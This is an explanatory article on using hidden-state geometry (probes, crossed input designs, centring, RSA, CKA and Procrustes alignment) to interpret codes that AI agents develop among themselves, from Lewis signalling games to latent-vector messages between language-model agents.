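# Using the geometry of hidden states to interpret codes that AI agents develop among themselves

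## Emergent codes and the hidden states behind them

An emergent code is a system of messages that artificial agents settle on through interaction or training, without anyone specifying what the messages mean. Agents develop such codes when they have to cooperate and one of them has information that another needs. The messages may be arbitrary symbols, shortened text, or the lists of numbers that a neural network computes internally. Outsiders may understand almost nothing of a code that works well for the agents. *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (van der Wal, de Boer and colleagues, 2020) describes the languages of neural agents as not interpretable by humans, and adds that researchers know little about their meaning or syntax.

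Geometric interpretation is one way to find out what information an emergent code carries. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, which an analyst can treat as a point in a space of many dimensions. Distances between the points, directions through them and subspaces (such as a plane within the larger space) may show which differences in the world the agents represent.

### The signalling game

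In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games, the simplest setting in which a code arises, to explain how conventions of language could start without earlier conventions. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 publications in *Emergent Language* and credited Lewis's game with shaping much of the computer science research that followed.

In the game, a sender sees the state of the world but cannot act on it, so it sends a signal to a receiver, who sees only the signal and chooses an act. The smallest version has two states (1 and 2), two signals (A and B) and two acts (1 and 2), and both players win if the act matches the state. Players who could talk beforehand would agree on a code.

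In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues studied what happens when the two players cannot talk and learn only from winning. The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one A ball and one B ball. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball for each act. Both players draw at random from the relevant urn and put the ball back. After a win, each player adds another ball matching the one just drawn; after a loss, nothing changes. Suppose the state in the first round is 2, the sender draws A and the receiver draws 2. They win, so the sender's urn for state 2 now holds two A balls and one B, and the sender will signal A in that state with probability two thirds. The receiver will respond to A with act 2 with the same probability. Every further win with this pairing strengthens it. Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability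 1, the share of wins approaches 100%, and that the players end up with one of the two possible codes, which are equally likely.

The rules, the rewards and the starting urns do not favour either code, so even someone who knew all of them would have to examine the particular pair of players to learn what A means.

Simulated learners of this kind fail to reach a complete code more often as the number of states grows. According to *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021), they fail in about 9% of runs with three states, 21% with four and 59% with eight. In the failed runs, the players get stuck using the same signal for more than one state, and they win only part of the time. An analyst therefore cannot assume that a code that earns reward distinguishes every state.

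Neural networks can play the same game with photographs. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a 2017 version in which both agents see the same two pictures, say a dog and a car, drawn from about 500 categories. The sender is shown which picture is the target and sends one symbol from a fixed alphabet. The receiver, which sees the pictures in random order, has to pick the target. Training adjusts both networks' weights according to whether the receiver picks correctly, and no one assigns meanings to the symbols.

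### Three kinds of code

Agents trained from scratch, like those in the photograph game, usually send discrete symbols. An observer can keep a complete record of which symbols went with which inputs and what the receiver did next. Sometimes the record suggests what the symbols mean. In one system that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, the message for pizza was 5261 2250 5211, where 5261 stood for food, 2250 for baked food and 5211 for pizzas. Often the record is not enough, because the observer does not know where one "word" ends and the next begins, or whether a symbol keeps its meaning from one context to another.

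Agents built on language models start with human language and may drift into a shorthand of abbreviations and repurposed words. Being able to read every message helps an observer but can also mislead, because the agents may not act on a word's ordinary meaning. Lazaridou and Baroni report early cases of such drift. In one, a constraint kept a pair of agents' sentences fluent, but nothing tied the word "dogs" to dogs, so it could just as well have referred to cats. In another, agents with a pre-trained language model came to interpret "Mike has a hat" as "Mike has a yellow hat" in contexts that did not support the inference.

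In hidden-state messages, one network passes internal vectors directly to another instead of using symbols. Small agents pass a single vector. Language models might pass embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the model's input), the states of a later layer, or cached keys and values (stored vectors that let the model refer back to earlier text). Lazaridou and Baroni point out that such a vector channel amounts to one more layer in a single large network, and that learning signals can flow back through it from receiver to sender. An observer can copy every number in a message, but counting repeats doesn't help interpret it, because it has no alphabet or word boundaries and two messages are rarely identical.

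### Where reading the messages goes wrong

The natural first step in interpreting any of these codes is to match messages with inputs. A symbol that appears mostly with pictures of dogs may mean "dog", but it may instead correspond to something else those pictures share, such as brightness or background. Lazaridou and Baroni note that the photograph game does not require names for 500 categories. Agents might succeed with as few as two symbols by comparing average pixel intensity in patches of the two pictures. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) reports a replication in which agents still succeeded when the pictures were pure random noise. In some games with several turns, the agents learned to convey the information through the number of turns they took before stopping, and the symbols carried none of it.

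A subtler failure can occur even when messages have the structure they appear to have. In *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, Freeborn (2025) discusses an argument by the philosopher Travis LaCroix about a game with four states, for example a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit and a blue suit. One sender signals the garment and another signals the colour. The receiver gets both signals and learns to pick the right state every time. Judged by its signals alone, the code is compositional, because each part makes its own contribution to the whole.

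Now the second sender replaces "red" with a new word, "rouge". A receiver that understood "dress" should still be able to narrow the possibilities to two. The standard learner cannot, because it stores one response for each pair of signals and has none for "dress, rouge". It therefore loses both bits of information that a full message carries. The change affects half of all messages, so the average loss is one bit, whereas a receiver that understood the parts would lose half a bit. Freeborn then builds a receiver that learns from each part separately, and its average loss is about half a bit.

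Before the word changes, a record of messages and actions would hardly distinguish the two receivers. They differ in what they have stored, which an analyst can see only by altering the code or looking inside the agents.

### Hidden states, distances and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the last. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains how this works in a language model. The model splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. A common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token gets a vector, and successive layers blend in information from the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier.

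The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state. A 20-token message passing through 30 layers produces 600 hidden states, and they do not all contain the same information.

Single entries in a hidden state seldom mean much alone, so analysts compare whole vectors. The most common measure is cosine similarity. For vectors *a* and *b* it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries and |*a*| is the length of *a*. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1 although one is twice as long; (1, 2) and (2, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.

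We can expect this geometry to carry meaning because of how a network's layers compute. A layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of the numbers it receives. Nearby states give nearly equal sums and mostly lead to similar outputs, so training tends to separate states that call for different responses. Each weighted sum also, in effect, measures the state along one direction in the space.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features of their input, such as sentiment or grammatical number, as directions in the space of hidden states. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which networks represent all the features they use this way, from a weak form, in which they represent some of them this way. There are counterexamples to the strong form, such as language models that arrange the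 days of the week in a circle, while the weak form is so loose that it is hard to refute.

Learned codes can have this kind of structure without any human language in their training. In *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) trained a speaker network to send a 64-number vector to a listener network, which had to identify which of up to 20 objects the vector referred to. To find what a vector meant, they held it fixed, gave the listener other sets of objects, and recorded its choices. They then looked for human descriptions that picked out the same objects. From these matches, they collected pairs of vectors whose descriptions negated each other, such as "green" and "not green", and fitted a single linear map from one vector in each pair to the other.

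When the map was applied to new messages, the listener treated the resulting vectors as the negated description for 97% of individual objects, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its interpretation matched that description on every object in every sampled scene 45% of the time. Similar maps for "and" and "or" matched on 90% and 92% of individual objects, and on every object in every scene 37% and 19% of the time. So negation is close to a linear operation in this code, while "and" and "or" are only roughly linear.

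### Encoded and used

A message or hidden state *encodes* a piece of information if an analyst can decode the information from it. The receiver *uses* the information if changing it changes what the receiver does. A message can easily encode information that the receiver does not use. For example, a sender's network might compute an object's colour while working out its shape, and leave traces of the colour in the vector it sends. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen variable from hidden states, could then recover the colour accurately from the message, even if the receiver responds only to shape.

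Lowe and colleagues (2019), as cited by Lazaridou and Baroni, distinguish positive signalling, where messages reflect what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, where messages affect the receiver. Signalling can occur without listening, since a receiver may ignore even a very informative message. A drop in performance when the channel is removed is also not enough to show that the agents communicated, because the additional network capacity that came with the channel may have helped them learn even if they never communicated through it.

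*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes how to measure and change a concept that lies along a single direction in the hidden states. If *h* is a hidden state, *b* a fixed offset and *v* a direction of length 1, then (*h* − *b*) · *v* measures how strongly the concept is present. Adding a multiple of *v* to *h* changes that amount, and the network can then continue running from the altered state. The measurement gives evidence about what the state encodes, but testing whether the receiver uses that information requires changing the state and observing the receiver's behaviour.

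Failed attempts at decoding also need careful interpretation, because hidden states may encode the information in terms the probes didn't test. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes of its hidden states distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers instead probed for whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99%, so the hidden states did encode the board.

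### Translating "neuralese"

An earlier proposal was to translate such messages into English. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) called the vectors that trained agents exchange "neuralese" and suggested that a vector and an English phrase mean the same thing if they induce the same belief in a listener. This belief is a probability distribution over what the speaker may be seeing, given the message and the listener's own view. To translate a vector, their method picks, from phrases people used in the same game, the one whose distribution is closest to the vector's.

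Andreas and colleagues considered choosing translations that lead the listener to take the same actions, but rejected this with an example. One language has a separate word for each of three shapes; another has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the size of the shape. "Hexagon" ought to become "many", but in this game only "few" reliably gets the listener to pull the correct lever. A translation chosen for its effect on behaviour would leave a human reader with a false belief about what the agent had seen. They also proved that, for a listener who acts rationally, the reward lost by matching beliefs instead has a limit, which shrinks to zero as the beliefs produced by the message and its translation converge.

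The method worked better on simple games than on hard ones. In a driving game where two cars that cannot see each other must avoid a collision, a simulated human listener had to guess which of two situations a translated message came from. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 77% with messages that people had written. The method also needs transcripts of people playing the same game. Because it treats the messages as an unstructured list, it can find the nearest English phrase for a vector without showing how that vector relates to the others.

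### Questions for a geometric analysis

Geometry can describe those relations, and the first question is which variables the code carries. In the photograph game, the candidates include brightness, background and the contrast between the two pictures, as well as the category of the object. The Othello case shows the risk of testing only the categories that come naturally to people.

The receiver's hidden states could be arranged in at least two ways. Colour and garment might each have their own direction, so that "red" shifts a state in the same way whether it applies to a dress or a suit. Or each combination might sit at an unrelated point, as we would expect if the receiver stores every pair as a unit. Both arrangements would allow perfect play on familiar messages, but only the first gives the receiver an obvious way to understand a new combination.

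The sender and receiver can group the same inputs quite differently in their hidden states, because reward depends on the receiver's choice and the receiver can choose correctly without sharing the sender's grouping. An analysis of one agent's states therefore cannot replace an analysis of the other's. Even a close match between the two does not show that the grouping drives behaviour. One way to test this is to move a message along a supposed "colour" direction and check whether the receiver picks an object of a different colour.

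## Recording hidden states and choosing what to compare them with

To analyze the geometry of an emergent code, the analyst first runs the agents on a chosen set of inputs and saves their hidden states. Every later step depends on what those saved states cover, so the analyst has to make most of the choices before the run.

Recording hidden states requires access to the network's internals, which only the developer has if the model is closed. The language-model studies below therefore use models with downloadable weights, such as Qwen, Llama and Mistral. Running a closed agent's messages through an open model is a weak substitute, because the open model took no part in developing the code and may represent the same shorthand differently. If two closed models exchange hidden states as messages, an outsider cannot see the messages at all.

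### Sender, message and receiver

The sender's states just before it sends a message show which distinctions it could have expressed, and the receiver's states afterwards show which of those reached it and in what form. In the photograph game, Bouchacourt and Baroni found that the two agents' similarity structures (the set of all pairwise similarities among the same pictures) became more alike during training and less like that of the input. For example, two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input, −0.27 in the sender and −0.59 in the receiver. *Compositional properties of emergent languages in deep learning* (2020) reports that, in a related game, the sender kept the structure of the visual input fairly well but the receiver did not. In both cases, an analyst could not infer the receiver's states from the pictures.

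A receiver's hidden states also contain information it already had. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), each agent had to choose one action to suit its own state and another to suit its partner's. Accuracy on its own state was 97.5% with or without messages. Messages raised accuracy on the partner's state from 33.3% (chance) to 91.1%. Recording the receiver's hidden states before and after the message arrives helps separate what it already had from what the message added.

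Hidden-state messages are often converted on the way to the next agent, so it is worth saving both versions. In *LatentLens*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied LatentMAS, a system of language-model agents that work in sequence and pass on internal vectors instead of text. LatentMAS multiplies each hidden state by a matrix before feeding it back into the model as input, and later agents work from the result. Yang and colleagues trained probes to tell from 20 of these vectors whether a question concerned physics, chemistry or biology, and scored them by macro-F1, which weights rare and common classes equally. For the first agent in the sequence, running on Qwen3-8B, the score was 62% before the conversion and 52% after it. On Qwen3-4B, where the matrix changes almost nothing, the scores were 79% and 81%.

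In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) intercept messages at one fixed point, after the sender has built the message and before the receiver takes it in. If the message is a cache, they replace only the entries that the sender produced. The type of message limits what an analyst can find there. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), embeddings contain none of the sender's intermediate computation, hidden states contain some of it, and full caches contain more information than either.

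### Layer and position

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this vector as a shared memory that successive layers update. Analysts usually record the vector after each layer.

Early and late layers have different functions. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, gave three models questions such as which month comes four months after March. They computed the average difference between the states for two months and added it at one layer at a time. Adding it at the token for the starting month shifted the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. Adding the difference between two predicted months at the final token, where the model forms its prediction, worked mainly in the last third.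 This suggests using early and middle layers to study what a receiver took from a message, and later layers to study what it is about to do. The best layer also depends on the variable. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* reports that information about whether an answer is correct peaks in the middle of the network.

For short messages, an analyst can save the hidden states from every layer and decide later which layers to use. A 20-token message in a 30-layer model with 4,096 numbers per state takes up about 5 megabytes, at two bytes per number.

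Where in the text researchers record the state matters just as much. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had models solve logic problems in a fixed format and recorded the state at the end of set phrases, such as the label right before a result. The model has not yet written the result at that point, so a probe cannot simply pick it up from the text. In one analysis, Haim and McNamee ended every text with a full stop and recorded the state there, so any differences between the states had to come from the preceding text.

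The conclusion can depend on when hidden states are recorded. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe predicted which of 39 grid locations an agent occupied. It was right 34.8% of the time using states from before the agent's reasoning and 13.1% using states from after it, compared with 2.6% by chance.

Messages of different lengths need a common format before they can be compared, and the simplest method is to average the hidden states over positions. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) represents a step of reasoning by averaging a short run of neighbouring vectors. Averaging dilutes brief signals, however. Chun and colleagues found that true and false cases of an intermediate result separated sharply just before the model wrote the result, merged, and separated again when the model needed it for a later step. An average over the whole text would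 mostly reflect the positions where the two cases were not separated.

Joining the vectors end to end keeps their order, but turns 20 states of 4,096 numbers each into one vector of 81,920. Yang and colleagues compared single states with 20 joined ones on the harder task of identifying a question's subfield. For the first agent on Qwen3-8B, using joined states instead of single ones raised the score from 44% to 62% when the agent had written text, but lowered it from 47% to 23% when it had produced hidden-state messages. The extra dimensions alone cannot explain the fall, because the joined text states had just as many.

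### Inputs that vary one thing at a time

Suppose the test set has 80 red circles, 20 red squares, 20 blue circles and 80 blue squares, and the message carries only shape. Someone who guesses "red" for every circle and "blue" for every square would be right about the colour 80% of the time and could wrongly conclude that the message encodes colour. With 50 of each combination, the same guesses would be right half the time. This is a *crossed* design, in which every value of one variable occurs equally often with every value of the other.

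In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) trained an aerial observer to guide a ground vehicle with four symbols. The symbols predicted the goal's sector about as well as they predicted which way the vehicle had to steer. They conclude that the code mixes the two, but the steering direction depends partly on where the goal is, so a code for only one would also predict the other to some extent. Placing the vehicle so that each sector occurs equally often with each steering direction would show more clearly whether the code mixes them.

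Crossing has to hold in the recorded data as well as in the plan. Chauhan and Bera matched the codes of separately trained agents within each of four contexts. Because episodes ended once the vehicle succeeded, the contexts contained about 1,270, 485, 9 and 2 time steps on average. The last two matchings therefore used almost no data, and matching within contexts gave a worse result than a single matching for all contexts.

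The month questions pair each of twelve starting months with each of twelve intervals, giving 144 prompts. Each answer occurs once with each starting month, so the starting month alone does not predict the answer. For questions in ordinary prose, Chun and colleagues chose the correct answers first, which let them control how often each combination of answers occurred. They then wrote descriptions of applicants to fit those answers, shuffling the sentences and including irrelevant details.

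The test inputs should also present each subject in every format, so that the effects of subject and format can be separated. *HyLaT* (2026) shows that hidden-state messages from five datasets cluster by subject area, and presents this as evidence that the channel organises information by meaning. But datasets usually also differ in length, layout and instructions, any of which could produce the clusters.

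### Centring and scaling

Language-model states tend to have a few large components that are nearly the same for every input. These dominate cosine similarity and hide the differences that might carry a code. Take four states with three numbers each:

| Input | State | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | (10, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| red square | (10, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| blue circle | (10, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |
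| blue square | (10, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |

The raw cosine similarity is 100/102, or 0.98, between the red circle and the red square, and 98/102, or 0.96, between the red circle and the blue square. By this measure, all four states look nearly identical. Centring subtracts the average state, here (10, 0, 0), which changes the two similarities to 0 and −1.

Real messages show the same effect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared vectors from agents assigned to mathematics, science and code in their paper on *LatCom*, a system for compressing hidden-state messages. On grade-school maths problems, the average cosine similarity between pairs of agents was 0.61 to 0.77 before centring and 0.06 to 0.07 after it. The high values before centring mostly reflect a direction that all the vectors share.

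Centring does not help with a large component that varies. If the first number above ranged from 8 to 12 with the length of the message, it would still outweigh colour and shape. An analyst can rescale each component to the same spread, but this also amplifies components that contain only noise. Another option is to remove the directions of greatest variation, but this may also remove the code. The safest approach is to report results with and without these steps.

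Haim and McNamee scaled every state to the same length to limit the influence of outliers. But they also found that in late layers, a state's length encodes information about the context that does not determine the next token. Scaling would discard this information, which could matter to someone asking what a sender had seen. Centring the states with and without a message separately can also discard information, because it removes any constant shift that the message caused.

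### More dimensions than data

If *d* + 1 points in *d* dimensions do not all lie on one flat surface of *d* − 1 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate them however they are assigned two labels. In a plane, for example, a straight line can separate three points into any two groups unless they all lie on one line. A line cannot always separate four points, such as when each pair of opposite corners of a square has its own label.

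A linear probe computes *w* · *x* + *b*, with *d* weights in *w* and one offset *b*. If each of *d* + 1 points is labeled +1 or −1, requiring the probe to output those labels gives *d* + 1 linear equations in *d* + 1 unknowns. When the points are in general position, these equations have a solution for any choice of labels.

Mabrok (2026) reports in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* that many current models have 4,096 numbers per state. A probe can therefore separate up to 4,097 states under any labelling. With 2,000 states, it can reach 100% training accuracy even on labels assigned by coin flips. Mabrok also estimates that the states of six small models lie near curved surfaces with only 1–3% as many dimensions as the space around them. This does little to stop a probe from fitting random labels, because a curved surface can bend through many of the surrounding dimensions,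 and a probe can exploit even small variations in those dimensions.

Held-out data exposes this kind of memorisation, because the probe trained on coin flips will be right about half the time on new items. But if red objects are mostly circles in both the training and the test data, a code for shape will still pass a test for colour. Near-duplicates shared between the training and test data cause a similar problem, which *The belief-action gap in language model agents* avoids by keeping all examples of each environment state in the same part of the data.

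Trying many layers and positions also inflates the best score. Suppose a message contains nothing about colour, and an analyst tests each of its 600 hidden states on 200 held-out items. If the tests were independent, the best state would score about 61% by luck. The analyst therefore has to choose the state using different data from the data used for the final score. Yang and colleagues kept the two separate when choosing their probes' settings, using three-way splits within the training data for the choice and five outer splits for scoring.

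Small or uneven classes make the scores harder to interpret. Of the 191 questions that Yang and colleagues used, 92 were about chemistry and 15 about biology. A probe that always predicted "chemistry" would be right 48% of the time, though its macro-F1 would be only 22%. They therefore reported the score of a probe that received only zeros as input. Zhang and Emu instead shuffled the labels and measured how much a probe appeared to find, which gives a baseline for the same states and sample size.

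### Comparison conditions

Even a valid probe result on crossed inputs does not show where the information came from. Finding out requires recordings from other conditions, taken with the same inputs, at the same layers and, as far as possible, at the same positions.

| Condition | Explanation it can help rule out |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | The architecture and the inputs produce the pattern without any learning. |
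| Single agent | The model forms the pattern whenever it works on the task, even alone. |
| No message | The receiver gets the information from its own input or instructions. |
| Other-example message | Any message of this kind produces the pattern, whatever its content. |
| Plain-English paraphrase | The pattern comes from the content and would appear in any wording. |

Haim and McNamee recorded hidden states from untrained versions of their models. For agents built on a language model, it is also useful to record a version from before the agents developed the code, since an untrained network lacks English as well as the code.

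The single-agent and no-message conditions are easy to confuse, but a team of agents adds roles, instructions and computation even if nothing passes between its members. Yang and colleagues therefore included a condition that kept the earlier agents' instructions in the final agent's context but left out the vectors. On Qwen3-4B, the instructions alone raised average accuracy from 77.1% to 79.2%. A no-message condition is worth recording even for a system that performs well, because *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* found that removing the transfer between agents did not hurt performance in maths and science.

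Leaving out a message also shortens the receiver's input, so Yang and colleagues ran another version with zero vectors in the message's place to keep the positions aligned. A real message produced for a different input, called an other-example message, keeps more of the original form. Zhang and Emu used four of these for each question, taken from the same test set and of roughly matching length, and averaged the results. They used noise and scrambled vectors only for diagnosis, because a receiver may react to how unusual such inputs are. These recordings can also be used to prepare substitution tests, which show whether the receiver uses the message's content.

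The paraphrase should describe the input in ordinary words, at a similar length. If the receiver's states are arranged the same way after the paraphrase as after the code, that supports the proposed meaning, but it also shows that the arrangement is not specific to the code.

It is worth checking that saved states reproduce the original run before altering them. Yang and colleagues fed theirs back in unchanged and got exactly the same accuracy on all seven benchmarks for both models.

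## Comparing similarity structures between agents, messages and meanings

An analyst can use the saved hidden states to find out whether the sender and the receiver represent the same objects in the same way. This involves comparing the relations between objects, such as whether two pictures that lie close together in the sender also lie close together in the receiver. Comparing the vectors entry by entry does not work because each network has its own coordinates, so the third number in a sender's state does not correspond to the third number in a receiver's. The two states may also have different numbers of entries.

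### The RSA score

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare models with brains. The analyst takes *N* items, computes the similarity of every pair in the first network, and does the same in the second. This gives two lists of *N*(*N* − 1)/2 numbers. The RSA score is the correlation between them:

RSA = ρ(*s*, *t*),

where *s* lists cos(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) for every pair of items in the first network, *t* lists the same pairs in the second, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the numbers and ignores their size. A score of 1 means that both networks rank the pairs in the same order from least to most similar, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

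Suppose a sender and a receiver both represent four objects with the vectors in the last column:

| Object | Input | Both agents |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| red square | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| blue circle | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| blue square | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

The sender's and receiver's vectors are identical, so the sender-receiver score is 1. In the input, the vectors for the red circle and the blue square point in opposite directions, as do those for the red square and the blue circle. These two pairs have a similarity of −1, and the other four pairs have 0. In the agents, the vectors for the two red objects are opposite each other, and so are those for the two blue ones.

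The RSA score between agents and input depends on how the six pairs rank in each space. The two pairs at −1 share rank 1.5, and the four at 0 share rank 4.5. Subtracting the average rank of 3.5 leaves −2 for each opposite pair and 1 for each of the others. Multiplying the two spaces' values pair by pair gives −2 four times and 1 twice, for a total of −6. Dividing by 12, the sum of the squared values in either space, gives a score of −0.5.

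The agents still encode both colour and shape. Their first number gives the shape, and the product of their two numbers is 1 for red objects and −1 for blue ones. But red objects now occupy one pair of opposite corners of a square and blue objects the other, so no straight line separates the colours and a linear probe for colour would fail. RSA measures how a network arranges the items rather than what an analyst could decode from it.

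A perfect score also doesn't determine which of the sender's vectors matches which of the receiver's. If the receiver swapped its vectors for the red circle and the red square, all its pairwise similarities would stay the same and the sender-receiver score would still be 1, but the sender's vector for the circle would now match the receiver's vector for the square. *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (2026) notes more generally that evidence about relations doesn't necessarily determine a unique match between two agents' representations. The ambiguity matters only if it affects what the agents have to do together, and resolving it then requires information from outside the similarity structure, such as behaviour.

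### Topographic similarity

The same calculation works for discrete messages. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between distances among meanings and distances among the messages that express them. Van der Wal and colleagues treat it as a case of RSA. The distance between two meanings is usually the number of attributes on which they differ, and the distance between two messages is usually the minimum number of edits needed to turn one into the other.

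If the messages for the four objects, in the order of the table, are aa, ab, ba and bb, the first letter gives the colour and the second the shape. The edit distance between two messages then equals the number of attributes in which their objects differ, so the score is 1. If the messages are instead aa, bb, ab and ba, they match the agents' vector code, with "a" for 1 and "b" for −1, and the score against the meanings is again −0.5. Both codes give every object its own message, so a receiver could play perfectly with either.

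A low topographic similarity score is weak evidence that a code lacks reusable parts. Suppose a sender has one word for each colour (r, b) and each shape (c, s) but varies their order, sending rc, sr, cb and bs for the four combinations. Every pair of messages is two edits apart, so the correlation between message distances and meaning distances is undefined, although anyone who knows the four words can read every message. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) adds that a compositional code may also score low because of synonyms and homonyms, and reports separate measures of each alongside topographic similarity. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) describes a measure that ignores order. It also proposes a variant for codes that fuse two attributes into one symbol, which takes the highest topographic similarity found when pairs of attributes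 count as one.

Even a code with perfect word order may score below 1. If each attribute has its own letter position, the objects described by abab and baba differ in four attributes, but abab can be turned into baba with two edits, by dropping the first "a" and adding one at the end. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) therefore computes the score of a perfect code on the same objects and reports the emergent code's score as a fraction of it.

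### Linear CKA and Procrustes alignment

RSA discards everything except the order of the similarities. Two other common measures keep more. For both, stack the vectors for the *N* items as the rows of a matrix *X* for the first network and *Y* for the second, and centre each column. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = |*X*ᵀ*Y*|² / (|*X*ᵀ*X*| |*Y*ᵀ*Y*|),

where |*M*| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *M*. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every feature of one network and every feature of the other. The score runs from 0 to 1. According to *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), linear CKA picked out corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starts, which several rival measures failed to do.

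Procrustes alignment turns one cloud of points until it fits the other as closely as possible. It finds the matrix *Q* that minimises

|*X* − *YQ*|, with *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*,

so that *Q* can rotate and reflect the points but cannot stretch them. The two spaces need the same number of dimensions, which the analyst can arrange by adding zeros to the shorter vectors. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, score the result by the correlation between *X* and the rotated *Y*. They also use a looser method, linear predictivity, in which *Q* can be any matrix.

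RSA, CKA and this Procrustes score are all unaffected by rotation, reflection and a change of overall scale. RSA with cosine similarity is also unaffected by the lengths of individual vectors, but CKA and Procrustes depend on them.

For the four objects, *X*ᵀ*X* and *Y*ᵀ*Y* each have two entries of 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the denominator of CKA is 32. The only nonzero entry of *X*ᵀ*Y* is a 4, which links the agents' first number to shape. The numerator is therefore 16, and the score between agents and input is 0.5. Procrustes also gives 0.5, because a rotation can line up the shape axes but the agents' other axis remains unrelated to colour.

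RSA gives −0.5 where CKA gives 0.5. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains that both use the table of dot products between items, but RSA leaves out each item's product with itself and subtracts the average of the remaining products from each of them. In this example, the products between different items contribute nothing to the numerator of CKA, so the whole 0.5 comes from each item's product with itself.

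The CKA score is also weaker than it looks, because 0.5 is the lowest value possible here. There are 24 ways to assign the agents' four vectors to the four objects. Eight of them keep the input's opposite pairs together and score 1 on both measures. The other sixteen score −0.5 on RSA and 0.5 on CKA, so a random assignment averages 0 on RSA and 0.67 on CKA. Even a perfect score on four objects is poor evidence of more than chance, since a third of random assignments would produce it.

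Stretching the axes unequally reveals another disagreement. Suppose two agents represent colour and shape along separate axes. One weights colour three times as heavily as shape and represents the red circle as (3, 1), while the other does the reverse and represents it as (1, 3).

| Comparison | RSA | Linear CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original sender and receiver | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Those agents and the input | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
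| Colour tripled and shape tripled | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.6 |

The last two agents hold exactly the same information, and a linear probe could read both attributes from either. Linear predictivity would give them a perfect score. But when there are more dimensions than items, an unrestricted linear map can fit any set of points to any other, just as a probe can fit random labels, so the score is meaningful only on held-out items.

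### Agents that agree with each other but not with the pictures

In 2018, Bouchacourt and Baroni applied RSA to the photograph game. The input vectors for their pictures came from a network trained to classify images, so pictures of the same kind of object already lay close together. The two pictures in each round always showed different kinds of object, so the agents could have communicated by preserving this structure in their hidden states. Bouchacourt and Baroni therefore expected the similarity structures of the sender and receiver to become more like each other and more like that of the input.

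They trained 100 pairs of agents, each from a different random seed, on pictures of 463 concepts such as "beaver" and "bayonet". They then computed RSA scores on 4,610 new pictures, about ten for each concept. Ninety-six pairs learned to communicate, which meant earning at least 80% of the possible reward. In these pairs, the sender-receiver score averaged 0.98, while each agent's score with the input was 0.33. In the four pairs that failed, the sender-receiver score was lower (0.39) and the scores with the input were higher (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver).

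Two agents that look at the same pictures may resemble each other even without communicating, because both resemble the input. A partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains after accounting for the input. It equals (*r* − *pq*) / √((1 − *p*²)(1 − *q*²)), where *r* is the sender-receiver score and *p* and *q* are the agents' scores with the input. For the averages above, the partial correlation is 0.98 for the successful pairs and 0.20 for the failed ones. Shared input therefore explains almost none of the agreement between successful agents and about half of it in the four failures.

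Pictures of the same concept became less similar, relative to other pairs, as the agents' representations drifted away from the input. In the input, the average similarity of two pictures of the same concept was 1.94 standard deviations above the average for all pairs, and in the sender it was 0.57. For broader classes such as mammals or furniture, the figure fell from 0.61 to 0.30. The drift could have come from the agents grouping all dogs together, since the game never required them to tell one dog from another, but these figures would then have risen. The similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 in the input to 0.94 in the sender and 0.95 in the receiver.

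The overall RSA score could hardly have shown this. Each concept has ten pictures, so only about 0.2% of the 10.6 million picture pairs show the same concept twice. An agent could therefore scramble the similarities among pictures within every concept and barely change the score.

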